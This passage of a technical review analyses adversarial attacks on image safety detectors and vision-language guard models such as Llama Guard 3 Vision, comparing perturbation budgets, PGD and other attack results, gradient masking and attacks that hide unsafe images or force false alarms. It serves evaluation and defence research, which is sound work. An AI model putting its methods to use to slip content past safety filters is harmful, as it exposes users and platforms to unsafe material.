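Croce and colleagues ran some of their tests with an L∞ budget of 4/255 and again with an L2 budget of 3. Changing every value by the full 4/255 gives an L2 norm of about 6.1, about twice the L2 budget. Spread evenly, an L2 norm of 3 changes each value by only about 2/255. But the L2 budget also allows nine values to change from 0 to 1, since √9 = 3. This would turn three black pixels white, which the L∞ budget doesn't allow.

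Which budget helps an attacker more depends on the detector's gradient g. If the score is linear, the best change lowers it by ε‖g‖₁ under an L∞ budget and by ε‖g‖₂ under an L2 budget. In the earlier toy detector, whose gradient has the same size at every input, the L∞ budget of 4/255 lowers the score by about 0.24 and the L2 budget of 3 by about 0.12. If a gradient with the same L2 norm is spread over only 1% of the inputs, the L2 attack still lowers the score by 0.12, but the L∞ attack lowers it by only 0.024 because most of the inputs it may change have no effect.

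Real models differ in the same way. Croce and colleagues' picture-similarity test included LipSim, which its developers designed to resist L2 changes. Its most robust version had a robust accuracy of 32.8% under the L∞ budget and 53.1% under the L2 budget. A large CLIP encoder retrained against L∞ changes scored 65.4% and 52.2%, respectively. The ranking changes with the norm, so a claim that one model is "more robust" has to specify which norm was used.

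### Published budgets on one scale

An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers often write the perturbation budget ε as a fraction of 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 allows each colour value to change by up to eight levels.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) used the largest budget compared here. They attacked guard models, which screen a user's picture and text before another model answers. Their attack makes harmless pictures look unsafe so that the guard rejects legitimate requests, whereas the other attacks hide unsafe content. In both kinds of attack, the budget limits how much a picture may change.

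| Study | ε (L∞) | Brightness levels | Share of full range | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | 0.01 | 2.55 | 1.0% | Detectors of unsafe images |
| Croce and colleagues | 4/255 | 4 | 1.6% | Similarity judgements, landmark search |
| Croce and colleagues | 8/255 | 8 | 3.1% | Detectors of pornographic images |
| Shi and colleagues | 8/255 | 8 | 3.1% | Guard models |
| Shi and colleagues | 16/255 | 16 | 6.3% | Guard models |

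The 2.55-level figure assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1. Qu and colleagues give ε = 0.01 without stating a range next to it, and many networks rescale their input. CLIP's standard preparation divides pixel values by about 0.27. If the limit applied after that step, the attacks on the CLIP-based detectors would have changed each pixel value by at most about 0.7 of a brightness level. The 0-to-1 scale is more common and is probably the one they used.

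The largest budget in the table is about six times the smallest. The budgets in the two studies of NSFW detectors differ by a factor of three, so their robust accuracies are not directly comparable. A detector that scores higher at 0.01 than another does at 8/255 may do so only because the attack was weaker.

However, a larger budget does not always make an attack much more successful. When Shi and colleagues doubled ε from 8/255 to 16/255, their attack success rate against Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision rose from 78.4% to 82.8% on one set of photographs. Across four guard models and two sets of photographs, the gain was between 1.7 and 5.3 percentage points. Most of the pictures that fooled these guards at 16/255 would probably have done so with a smaller budget.

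### What a budget guarantees and what it assumes

An L∞ budget keeps every pixel value within ε of the original, so the scene normally stays recognizable. Suppose an outline separates values of 0.30 and 0.70. At ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the attack can only shrink the difference from 0.40 to about 0.34, so the outline remains. But the attack can erase a faint texture or replace it with a different one, because neighbouring values such as 0.50 and 0.52 are close enough for it to swap their order.

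The norm does not measure how visible a change is. Raising every value in a photograph by eight levels makes it slightly brighter, which few viewers would notice without the original beside it. Raising and lowering alternate bands by eight levels gives the same L∞ and L2 norms, but the bands may show up clearly in a smooth sky. Shifting the whole photograph sideways by one pixel can give a much larger L∞ norm, because values along a sharp edge can change by almost the full range, yet nobody would see the difference. Visibility also depends on the screen, the viewing distance and how closely someone looks.

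Calling a perturbation imperceptible is therefore an assumption about what people can see, which the choice of ε cannot establish. Qu and colleagues treat a small ε as ensuring imperceptibility and illustrate the result with sample pictures. Shi and colleagues show pictures before and after the attack at both of their budgets and describe them as visually indistinguishable. Sample pictures are useful evidence, but they show only the cases the researchers selected. Asking people to tell altered pictures from originals would be a stronger test.

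A change that hides unsafe content from a detector also does not have to be invisible. Viewers only need to recognize the picture, and some grain may not matter. In Shi and colleagues' scenario, however, visible noise could give the attack away, because unsuspecting users have to download the altered pictures and pass them on. Real attackers can exceed the perturbation budgets that researchers set for their experiments, so robust accuracy at 8/255 does not show that a detector will withstand changes of 12/255.

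### LPIPS: a learned measure of visible difference

Pixel norms match human vision poorly, so researchers also use measures fitted to human judgements. The best known is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares two pictures by the internal values they produce in a neural network, commonly AlexNet, an early image classifier.

Both pictures pass through the network. At several layers and at every position in the picture, LPIPS takes the list of values that the network computes there and scales it to length 1. It then subtracts one picture's list from the other's, multiplies each difference by a learned weight, squares the results and adds them up. The final distance averages over positions and sums over layers:

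d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (f̂ₗₚ(x) − f̂ₗₚ(x′))‖²

Here l is a layer, Nₗ is its number of positions, p is a position, f̂ is the scaled list, w holds the weights and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. If the scaled lists at one position are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) and the weights are 1 and 0.5, the weighted differences are −0.2 and 0.1. That position contributes 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 to its layer's average. Identical pictures have a distance of 0.

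The weights come from a forced-choice task. People saw a small image patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version that looked closer to the original. Training adjusted the weights to make the distances agree with these choices as often as possible.

Shi and colleagues report that their attack on Llama Guard 3 Vision produced an LPIPS of 0.2089 at 8/255 and 0.3124 at 16/255. Doubling the budget thus raised the measured difference by about half, while the attack success rate rose by only 4.4 points. The researchers call both LPIPS values low, but this is hard to accept from the numbers alone because LPIPS has no fixed threshold above which people notice a change. The LPIPS between each photograph and an ordinary compressed copy of it would be a useful reference.

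LPIPS has a further weakness in this setting because it relies on a neural network whose output small perturbations can distort. R-LPIPS is a version built to resist them, yet in the similarity test by Croce and colleagues, its agreement with people fell from 71.6% on unaltered examples to 16.2% after an attack with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Guessing would achieve 50%. An attack on a guard model does not target LPIPS directly, so it probably distorts the LPIPS value much less. Still, the value is less trustworthy for an adversarial picture than for a blurred or compressed one, because LPIPS was trained on images of the latter kind.

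### How the image's path changes a perturbation

Experiments often apply the perturbation immediately before the picture enters the network. A picture on a website is first saved as a file, then the site may compress it again, and the detector's software resizes it. Each of these steps can weaken or alter the perturbation.

Croce and colleagues perturbed their images after resizing them to 224 × 224, so their results do not include the effect of resizing. In one of their similarity datasets, the original patches were only 64 × 64 pixels, so enlarging them first gave the attack about 12 times as many values to change. Such results measure the weakness of the network alone, not of the whole system around it.

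Shrinking a picture replaces groups of neighbouring pixels with weighted averages. If a detector halves the height and width, each new value might be the average of a 2 × 2 block. Changes of +8, −8, +8 and −8 levels then average to zero, while four changes of +8 average to +8. With this plain averaging, resizing can remove fine patterns but can't make the largest change bigger. A 512 × 512 picture from Stable Diffusion has more than five times as many values as the picture its checker examines, so a perturbation calculated for the smaller picture doesn't determine the full-size one.

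Saving the result as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds every value to a whole brightness level. At ε = 4/255 or 8/255, a pixel that has moved by the full budget is already at a whole level, so rounding doesn't change it. At ε = 0.01, the limit is 2.55 levels. A value that rises from 100 to 102.55 would round to 103, which is outside the budget, so enforcing the budget strictly means rounding down to 102. For most perturbations, rounding errors should matter little, because each is at most half a level and their directions are unrelated to the gradient, so they largely cancel. But if every change is below half a level, rounding removes the whole perturbation.

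JPEG compression is less predictable, because it removes some parts of a perturbation and enlarges others. It splits the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block with 64 numbers for coarse and fine patterns, and rounds each number to a multiple of a step size. The steps are generally larger for fine patterns, which people see less well. If a number is 43 and the step is 20, JPEG rounds it to 40. A perturbation that raises the number to 47 disappears, because 47 also rounds to 40. If the perturbation raises it to 51, the result rounds to 60, so a change of 8 becomes a change of 20.

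Shi and colleagues measured how well their altered pictures survive such processing. They used ε = 8/255 against Llama Guard 3 Vision and processed the pictures before passing them to the guard.

| Processing before the guard | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 71.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 67.0% |
| Average smoothing | 61.4% |

The attack kept about nine-tenths of its original success rate after JPEG compression and a little under four-fifths after average smoothing. Shi and colleagues infer that the perturbation is not only fragile fine detail. The results are consistent with this, since the two methods that blur neighbouring pixels together lowered the success rate more than JPEG did but still left most attacks working.

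These percentages may not carry over to hidden unsafe content. Smoothing that weakens a perturbation on a harmless photograph moves the guard back towards the correct answer, but on an unsafe picture it might weaken the perturbation and also blur details that the detector relies on. The guard models also take text as input along with the picture, and their networks differ from CLIP ViT-L/14 and NudeNet. Still, the measurements show that a perturbation can survive ordinary image processing, so a site cannot rely on compressing its uploads for protection.

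### Random noise needs a much larger budget

Random noise within UnsafeBench's limit of 0.01 changed almost no labels, but that comparison slightly favours the directed attacks. An L∞ limit caps only the largest change, and Gaussian noise is mostly near zero, so it has a smaller L2 norm than an attack that moves every pixel by the full 0.01. This difference is far too small to explain the gap between the results for random noise and the directed attacks.

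Much stronger noise does affect detectors. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) studied how to stop image generators from producing nudity. They used NudeNet's confidence to decide which generated pictures the retraining should concentrate on. To learn how the method would cope with an unreliable detector, they corrupted the pictures by controlled amounts to find where NudeNet's confidence begins to degrade. Their method still did better than the standard ones when NudeNet's signal was substantially weakened, so the detector's confidence still carried useful information about which pictures showed nudity.

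Noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, about 25 brightness levels, is plainly visible as grain, but in the toy detector it would have only about a fortieth of the effect of a directed change of 0.01 per pixel. When heavy noise misleads a real detector, it is probably because the noise has covered details the detector relies on, and a person would have trouble seeing those details too.

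## How often single detectors fail under attack

Published failure rates for detectors under attack range from less than 10% to 100%. They vary partly because the detectors and attack budgets differ, but much of the variation comes from how well each attack searched for a successful change. The broadest comparison is in UnsafeBench, where Qu and colleagues attacked seven detectors. Five were conventional: the Stable Diffusion checker, LAION's detector, NudeNet, Q16 and MultiHeaded. The other two were vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and answer in text.

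### Five conventional detectors at a budget of 0.01

For each detector, Qu and colleagues drew three random samples of 500 real photographs and three of 500 AI-generated images, all of which the detector had labelled correctly. They perturbed every picture separately with Gaussian noise, FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, within an L∞ budget of 0.01. Noise and FGSM took a single step, while PGD and DeepFool could take up to 100. Since the samples contain only pictures that the detector got right, robust accuracy starts at 1, and any loss is due to the perturbation.

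Q16 and MultiHeaded both use CLIP's image encoder. Q16 compares a picture's embedding with two stored embeddings, one for morally positive and one for morally negative content, and picks the closer one. MultiHeaded has five small classifiers on top of CLIP, for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images. Some of the same researchers trained it on 800 AI-generated pictures in an earlier project.

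The table gives the mean robust accuracy over the three samples, first for real photographs and then for AI-generated images.

| Detector | Gaussian noise | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.603 / 0.353 | 0.047 / 0.069 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| LAION NSFW detector | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.603 / 0.451 | 0.423 / 0.325 | 0.001 / 0.000 |
| NudeNet (binary classifier) | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.105 / 0.076 | 0.092 / 0.082 | 0.000 / 0.003 |
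| Q16 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.497 / 0.313 | 0.170 / 0.115 | 0.002 / 0.001 |
| MultiHeaded | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.707 / 0.474 | 0.321 / 0.157 | 0.001 / 0.001 |

A robust accuracy of 0.002 on a sample of 500 means that one picture was still classified correctly under attack. PGD therefore changed nearly every correct label of every conventional detector, with the smallest perturbation budget of any study compared above. Chance cannot explain this result, because if an attack succeeds on all 500 pictures in a random sample, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of all such pictures would withstand it.

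### Why the averages mislead

Qu and colleagues summarize each detector by the average of its four results. For the Stable Diffusion checker on real photographs, this gives:

(1.000 + 0.603 + 0.047 + 0.000) / 4 ≈ 0.413

PGD defeated the checker every time, so the checker's average, which implies that it withstands about two attacks in five, is misleading. The average also includes Gaussian noise, which isn't an attack and adds 0.25 to the average of any detector that ignores it. Without the noise, the checker's average falls to 0.217.

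An attacker can choose the method that works best, so the relevant figure is worst-case robust accuracy, the share of pictures that withstand every method tried. An average doesn't measure this, even if it covers only genuine attacks. A detector's worst-case accuracy can be no higher than the lowest number in its row, which is 0.003 or less for all five conventional detectors.

NudeNet has the lowest average on real photographs (0.299), and Qu and colleagues call it the most vulnerable of the detectors. They attribute this to training from scratch and advise developers to adapt large pre-trained models such as CLIP. But NudeNet's low average comes mainly from FGSM. It did better than the Stable Diffusion checker under DeepFool (9.2% against 4.7%), and the PGD results don't support the ranking because both detectors scored zero. NudeNet is also the only one of the five trained from scratch,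 and its network has a different design, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of pre-training even if the gap were real.

A budget of 0.01 is too large to rank these detectors. Suppose most pictures need a change of 0.001 to fool one detector and 0.005 to fool another. Both would score about zero at 0.01, even though fooling the second takes a change five times as large. Repeating PGD at several smaller budgets would show where each detector begins to fail and whether building on CLIP gives any protection.

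### Safe and unsafe pictures in one figure

An attack on a correctly labelled picture tries to make the detector flag a safe picture or miss an unsafe one. Qu and colleagues chose pictures by whether the detector had labelled them correctly, and they report one robust accuracy for each sample without separating these two kinds of attack.

The size of the dataset suggests that the samples contain many safe pictures. Among the real photographs, the sexual-content category has 352 unsafe pictures and 158 safe ones. The Stable Diffusion checker covers only this category, so a sample of 500 must include at least 148 pictures that are safe or come from another category. Even the whole category can't supply 500 correctly labelled pictures, because a checker with an F1 of 0.833 can have labelled at most about 409 of the 510 correctly.

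NudeNet's results on AI-generated images suggest that some samples were smaller than 500. Its robust accuracy under PGD is 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.000 across the three samples. In a sample of 500, robust accuracy must be a multiple of 0.002, so three equal results could average 0.002 or 0.004 but not 0.003. One picture still labelled correctly out of about 290 to 400 would round to 0.003. NudeNet's F1 score implies that it correctly labelled at most about 353 of the 544 AI-generated pictures in the category before the attack, so the three samples were probably the same set of roughly 290 to 350 pictures. This can't fully explain the sampling, because NudeNet's results on real photographs vary between samples even though the shortage of correctly labelled pictures is just as severe there.

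None of this changes the PGD result, because an attack that makes all of a detector's correct labels wrong also does so for unsafe pictures. Croce and colleagues tested unsafe pictures separately and found the same for LAION's detector at their larger budget.

The pooling matters much more for FGSM and DeepFool. Suppose a sample has 300 safe and 200 unsafe pictures, and 302 keep their correct label after FGSM, giving a robust accuracy of about 0.60. The attack hid 99% of the unsafe pictures if those 302 include all 300 safe ones and only 2 unsafe ones, but it hid none if they include all 200 unsafe ones. The FGSM column therefore doesn't show how often unsafe pictures get through.

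### Why AI-generated pictures did worse

Under FGSM, all five conventional detectors had lower robust accuracy on AI-generated pictures than on real ones. The gap was 25 percentage points for the Stable Diffusion checker, 23 for MultiHeaded, 18 for Q16, 15 for LAION's detector and 3 for NudeNet. Under DeepFool, four of the five again did worse on AI-generated pictures, while the Stable Diffusion checker did slightly better. Under PGD, there was no difference because robust accuracy was close to zero on both kinds.

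Qu and colleagues offer two explanations. The detectors tend to be less confident about AI-generated pictures, which suggests that these pictures start closer to the decision boundary. FGSM also raises the detectors' loss more on AI-generated pictures, which the researchers interpret as greater sensitivity to changes in them.

In a linear model, the smallest change per pixel value that reaches the decision boundary is the margin f divided by the gradient's L1 norm, ‖g‖₁. Low confidence (a small f) and high sensitivity (a large ‖g‖₁) therefore both make an attack easier. Here f is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct label. A picture with p = 0.99 has an f of about 4.6, and one with p = 0.90 has an f of about 2.2. If ‖g‖₁ is 300 for both, the first needs a change of about 0.015 per pixel value and the second about 0.007, so an attack with a budget of 0.01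 succeeds only on the second.

The evidence on confidence fits this account, but the evidence on loss is weaker than it looks. The loss is −log p, which rises slowly while a detector is confident and quickly once it is not. Suppose a detector is more confident about one picture than another but equally sensitive to changes in each, so that a perturbation lowers the log-odds of both by 3. The loss rises by about 0.17 for the confident picture and about 1.07 for the other. Low confidence alone would therefore produce a larger increase in loss, so the increase doesn't establish a second cause. Comparing changes in log-odds would separate the two. A second cause would be most useful for explaining the results for LAION's detector, because its median confidence is nearly the same on both kinds of picture.

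The researchers attribute the weakness to a difference between training and test images, since most of the detectors learned from real photographs. But training on AI-generated images evidently did not protect MultiHeaded, which learned only from such images and is more accurate on them without an attack. Under FGSM, its robust accuracy was 0.707 on real photographs and only 0.474 on AI-generated ones.

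Two other differences between the image sets could contribute. Unsafe pictures make up about 44% of the labelled AI-generated images and 36% of the real ones. If making an unsafe picture look safe is easier than the reverse, a sample with a larger share of unsafe pictures will have lower robust accuracy, whether the pictures are real or AI-generated. The AI-generated pictures also come mostly from one generator, Stable Diffusion, so the results may not hold for images from newer generators.

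### Vision-language models as detectors

A vision-language model can act as a detector if it is given a picture and asked whether the picture is safe. Qu and colleagues tested the open models LLaVA and InstructBLIP this way, each with about 7 billion parameters. They worded the question three ways and took the majority answer. Because the models sometimes answer in long sentences, they used a smaller language model, RoBERTa, to sort the answers into safe, unsafe and uncertain. They left GPT-4V out of the attacks because OpenAI does not give outsiders access to the model's gradients.

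They also fine-tuned LLaVA on 80% of the UnsafeBench images to create PerspectiveVision. They tested it on 500 correctly labelled pictures from the remaining 20%, a mix of real and AI-generated images, and on 500 pictures from MultiHeaded's training set, which PerspectiveVision had not seen.

| Model and pictures | Gaussian noise | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, real | 0.945 | 0.784 | 0.458 | 0.712 |
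| LLaVA, AI-generated | 0.959 | 0.648 | 0.469 | 0.587 |
| InstructBLIP, real | 0.995 | 0.621 | 0.163 | 0.472 |
| InstructBLIP, AI-generated | 0.999 | 0.648 | 0.324 | 0.565 |
| PerspectiveVision, benchmark test split | 0.986 | 0.960 | 0.936 | 0.926 |
| PerspectiveVision, MultiHeaded's pictures | 0.966 | 0.912 | 0.884 | 0.886 |

Vision-language models appear far more robust than the conventional detectors. Under PGD attack, LLaVA still correctly labelled 71.2% of the real photographs it had labelled correctly before, compared with 0.1% for LAION's detector. Qu and colleagues conclude that vision-language models are more resilient and that their fine-tuning significantly improves robustness.

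The DeepFool column gives a strong reason to doubt the PGD results for LLaVA and InstructBLIP. DeepFool is at a disadvantage when the budget is fixed, so PGD was the stronger attack on every conventional detector, but DeepFool was stronger against these two models. On real photographs, DeepFool left LLaVA with 45.8% of its correct labels, which means that PGD missed a successful change within the budget for at least a quarter of the pictures. LLaVA's worst-case robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.458, and InstructBLIP's at most 0.163. If the two attacks failed on different pictures, the true figures are lower. For LLaVA, the share of pictures that withstood both attacks could be as low as 17%.

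The way these models produce a verdict makes it harder to target with a gradient attack. The attack raises the probability of a chosen answer, such as "safe", but the model then writes its answer word by word, and RoBERTa classifies the finished text. Picking a word is a discrete step, so no gradient runs back from RoBERTa's verdict to the pixels. If the attack raises the probability of the word "safe" from 1% to 40%, but another first word still has a probability of 45%, the written answer may not change.

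LLaVA also gets its information about the picture from a CLIP encoder, and PGD defeated every CLIP-based detector at this budget. LLaVA uses more of the encoder's output than a single embedding, and its language model could in principle ignore a distorted encoding, but its training did not particularly reward doing that.

PerspectiveVision kept about 93% of its correct labels on the benchmark's test split under both attacks, so its results pass the comparison with DeepFool. But real robustness is hard to reconcile with its training, because the researchers fine-tuned it on ordinary labelled images without adversarial examples. Fine-tuning may have moved pictures further from the decision boundary, which would give some protection against small pixel changes. It may also have made the attack's target a poorer match for how the model now assigns labels. Robust accuracy alone cannot distinguish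 between these explanations.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradient gives an attack no useful direction, even though small changes that would fool the model still exist. PGD then fails, so robust accuracy looks high.

In the toy detector from earlier, a change of about 0.0033 per pixel value was enough to bring a picture's score down to the threshold. If the developer rounds the score to two decimal places before comparing it with the threshold, a tiny change to a pixel no longer affects the rounded score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. FGSM and PGD multiply their step by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so the picture never changes and robust accuracy under PGD rises to 100%.

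The detector is no safer, though, because an attacker who calculates the gradient of the score before rounding still needs a change of 0.0033.

Masking can also arise by accident. When a detector's loss is −log p, the gradient with respect to the log-odds has size 1 − p. If the detector is so confident that the computer stores p as exactly 1, the gradient is exactly 0. The attack on the vision-language models avoids this problem by minimizing the loss for the opposite label, −log(1 − p). The gradient of that loss with respect to the log-odds has size p, so it stays close to 1 when the model is confident. In those models, the all-or-nothing choice of words is more likely to cause problems.

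### Adaptive evaluation

Researchers guard against masking with adaptive evaluation, in which they design the attack for the model under test. For the rounding detector, an adaptive attack would leave out the rounding when it calculates gradients. For a vision-language model, it might target the exact format of the model's verdicts, or the difference in probability between "safe" and "unsafe". A standard attack applied unchanged to every model can give only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

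A few checks help to show whether an attack was strong enough:

- Several methods should run on the same pictures, and a picture should count as a failure if any of them succeeds.
- More steps and new starting points should make little difference. Croce and colleagues checked this by going from 50 steps to 1,000.
- Robust accuracy should never rise with the budget, because every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255.
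- At a budget of 255/255, the attack may replace the picture with any other picture, so a detector that sees only the picture should fail every time.
- Attacks that use no gradients should do no better than those that do.

The last two checks would have immediately shown the flaw in the rounding detector. PGD would still fail with an unlimited budget, even though replacing the unsafe picture with a blank one would get past the detector.

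In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used PGD against two vision-language models that answered questions about photographs, a different task from safety classification. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA answered 87.4% of 500 questions correctly on unaltered pictures, 79.0% at a budget of 8/255 and 51.4% at 255/255. These results are doubtful because the largest budget allowed the attack to turn every photograph into an unrelated one, yet the model still got about half the answers right.

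Part of the reason may be that a model can sometimes guess the answer to a question without looking at the picture, and that the scoring accepted partial matches. The other likely reason is the attack's weak search, which took only 5 steps at the smallest budget and 30 at the largest.

The results for the second model, Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, suggest that the search was weak. Its accuracy was 42.8% on unaltered pictures, 32.4% at a budget of 4/255 and 37.4% at 128/255. The five-point rise could be chance, since Fox and colleagues put the margin of error at 3 to 4 points. But with 32 times the budget, a thorough search should have reduced accuracy much further. The researchers interpret the lack of a further drop as a sign that Llama 3.2 Vision is less sensitive to large perturbations. Its accuracy without an attack was also far below the 75.2% that Meta reports on the full dataset, so their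 set-up may have suited the model poorly.

### Llama Guard 3 Vision

Meta's tests of its own safety model gave a less reassuring result than the tests on PerspectiveVision. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard model that Meta built by fine-tuning an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision. The model screens conversations for 13 kinds of harm. Prompt classification checks the user's picture and text together, while response classification also takes in another model's answer and checks whether that answer is harmful.

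The researchers ran PGD on the pictures in 100 harmful conversations and counted how many the guard labelled safe.

| Budget (L∞) | Harmful prompts labelled safe | Harmful responses labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21% | 6% |
| 8/255 | 70% | 22% |
| 128/255 | 82% | 27% |
| 255/255 | 82% | 27% |

The widely cited rise from 21% to 70% is therefore correct, but it applies only to prompt classification. Unlike the UnsafeBench figures, it also includes the 21 prompts that the guard missed without any attack. At 8/255, the guard still caught 30 of the 79 prompts it had originally caught, a robust accuracy of 38% in UnsafeBench's terms. For responses, it still caught 78 of 94, or 83%. With only 100 conversations, the 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points, much smaller than the 49-point rise.

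Response classification held up better because the attack could change only the picture, while the harmful content was in the text of the answer, as Chi and colleagues also conclude. Text may also explain why 18% of harmful prompts remained flagged at a budget of 255/255, since no picture can make a request harmless if its text is harmful by itself. For a detector that takes only pictures as input, the same result would suggest that the attack had failed. The check at an unlimited budget therefore has to account for any input the attacker cannot change.

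PGD's large step size is another reason to treat 70% as a lower bound. Each step was 0.1, about three times the budget of 8/255. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, each step pushed a value past the edge of its allowed interval, and the projection moved it back to the edge. Every value with a non-zero gradient would then have landed at one end of its interval or the other, never in between, which makes for a crude search. If the pixel values had already been rescaled to a wider range, as many networks require, the step would have been less extreme. Chi and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as a reasonable upper bound on the guard's vulnerability in practice, because the attack could use the harmful answer, which a real attacker may never see since flagged answers stay hidden. That reason applies only to response classification, so the 70% for prompts could still be too low.

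Llama Guard's robust accuracy of 38% and PerspectiveVision's 92.6% come from attacks with different budgets, since 8/255 is about three times 0.01, and the two models see different inputs. But both are vision-language models that developers fine-tuned for safety classification without adversarial training, and Llama Guard's result shows that such fine-tuning alone does not make a model robust. Chi and colleagues recommend adversarial training as a further step and advise against relying on Llama Guard as an image-only detector, a use Meta did not design it for.

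### Making guard models flag safe pictures

Chi and colleagues measured only attacks that hide harmful content. They note in a footnote that an attacker could also make a safe conversation look unsafe, but they doubt this would be useful. Shi and colleagues argue that it would be, because if a competitor or vandal spread enough altered pictures of landscapes or pets, frustrated users might lose trust in a service's guard and switch it off.

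The researchers tested four guard models: Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM. They used up to 100 photographs of everyday scenes from each of two collections. Without an attack, the guards flagged at most 0.4% of these photographs. Each guard also reads the user's request, which the attacker usually cannot know in advance, so the researchers measured success with three sets of requests: those used to prepare the attack, general questions that suit any picture, and realistic requests written for the particular picture. The table shows the results for the first and last sets on one of the collections at 8/255.

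| Guard model | Flagged, known requests | Flagged, realistic requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 98.4% | 78.4% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-Guard | 94.8% | 80.6% |
| ShieldVLM | 92.5% | 70.4% |

The attack could also determine the reason for the rejection. At a budget of 16/255, Llama Guard labeled about 80% of the altered pictures as violent crime when the attack targeted that category, and about 80% as sex-related crime when it targeted that one. When given the pictures without the text of the request, Llama Guard still flagged 75% from one collection and 78% from the other.

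The results with known requests, in the first column, are the closer comparison for a vision-language detector that uses the same prompt for every picture, because a white-box attacker knows that prompt. LLaVA-Guard failed on 96.7% of pictures in that setting, whereas PGD changed only 28.8% of LLaVA's correct labels on real photographs in UnsafeBench. The attack on LLaVA-Guard had about three times the perturbation budget, ran for up to 2,000 steps instead of 100, and pushed pictures only towards "unsafe". These differences prevent a direct comparison, but they make it hard to treat UnsafeBench's figures as evidence that vision-language models are robust in general.

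Shi and colleagues describe false alarms of this kind as a largely unexplored threat, but the UnsafeBench results contain some evidence of them for conventional detectors. Judging by the numbers, the Stable Diffusion checker's samples probably included safe pictures. If so, its robust accuracy of 0.000 means that PGD made it flag all of them, at about a third of the budget that Shi and colleagues used.

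A developer cannot solve the problem by making a detector stricter, because attackers can raise scores as well as lower them. In the toy detector, a budget of 0.01 moves the score by up to 0.15 either way. With a threshold of 0.20, an attacker can hide an unsafe picture that scores up to 0.35 and can make the detector flag a safe picture that scores as little as 0.05. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.10, an attacker can no longer hide unsafe pictures that score above 0.25. But the detector then flags every safe picture between 0.10 and 0.20 without any attack, and an attacker can make it flag any other safe picture that scores above −0.05. No threshold stops both attacks unless every unsafe picture scores at least 0.30 higher than every safe one. Otherwise, the developer has to reduce how far a small perturbation can move the scores.

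## What an attacker must know and control

A gradient attacker must know enough about the detector to calculate a perturbation and must be able to change the pixels that the detector examines. The researchers in the experiments described so far could do both, but a real attacker may not be able to. For example, anyone can download the Stable Diffusion checker, but a customer of an online image generator can't alter a picture on the company's servers before the check.

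### The whole detector or only its encoder

Croce and colleagues attacked LAION's detector once with access to the whole detector and once with access to only its public CLIP encoder. Both attacks ran for 200 APGD steps and could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The encoder-only attack moved each picture's embedding towards those of 16 pictures from the other class.

| What the attacker used | Unsafe pictures labelled correctly | Safe pictures labelled correctly |
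|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| Public CLIP encoder only | 28.2% | 13.1% |
| Encoder and classifier | 0% | 0% |

Out of 1,000 unsafe pictures, the detector would normally miss 4. It would miss 718 if the attacker had only the encoder, and all 1,000 if the attacker had the whole detector.

The encoder-only result describes a hypothetical situation, because LAION's classifier is public. Schuhmann released it, along with the embeddings used to train it, under a licence that lets anyone use the classifier, and NVIDIA's software downloads it from LAION's repository. The relevant figure for the detector that people actually use is therefore 0%. The 28.2% figure is a rough guide for an organisation that trains a private classifier on public CLIP embeddings.

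### Why hiding the classifier protects little

An attacker who has the encoder can calculate how to move an image's embedding, which is the classifier's only input, toward a chosen target. The embeddings of ordinary safe pictures are suitable targets. A useful detector has to label most of these pictures safe, so the attacker can predict that it will label similar embeddings safe without seeing the classifier.

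A simplified classifier makes this precise. Suppose it computes f(z) = w · z + b from an embedding z and flags the picture if f(z) is positive. The attacker doesn't know w or b, but has some safe pictures whose embeddings average to μ. Moving z a fraction r of the way towards μ gives:

f(z + r(μ − z)) = (1 − r) f(z) + r f(μ)

Because f is linear, f(μ) is the average of the safe pictures' scores, which is negative if the classifier labels them all correctly. With f(z) = 3 and f(μ) = −5, the score reaches zero at r = 3/8. Every linear classifier that labels those safe pictures correctly has such a crossing point, whatever its weights are. If the classifier scores them further below zero, with f(μ) = −9, the crossing point comes sooner, at r = 1/4.

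Knowing the weights still helps, because the attacker can take a shorter route to the boundary. Suppose the embeddings are two-dimensional, with w = (1, 0), b = 0, z = (3, 0) and μ = (−5, 6). The shortest route to the boundary has length 3, while the route towards μ crosses it after 3.75. Without the weights, the attacker must therefore move the embedding 25% further in this example. The attack will fail on some pictures because the pixel budget doesn't allow the extra distance. The real classifier is also non-linear, so it may still flag an embedding that lies between the safe examples. Both effects could contribute to the 28.2%.

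Keeping a detector's reference pictures secret protected it even less. Croce and colleagues also tested their detector that compares a picture with stored examples, using an ordinary CLIP encoder and counting only the safe and pornographic classes. Accuracy on unsafe images fell from 99.4% to 4.2%, even though the attacker didn't know the stored pictures. This is probably because the detector decides by cosine similarity to example pictures, and the attack increases almost exactly that. But it used a different CLIP encoder from LAION's detector, which may explain part of the gap.

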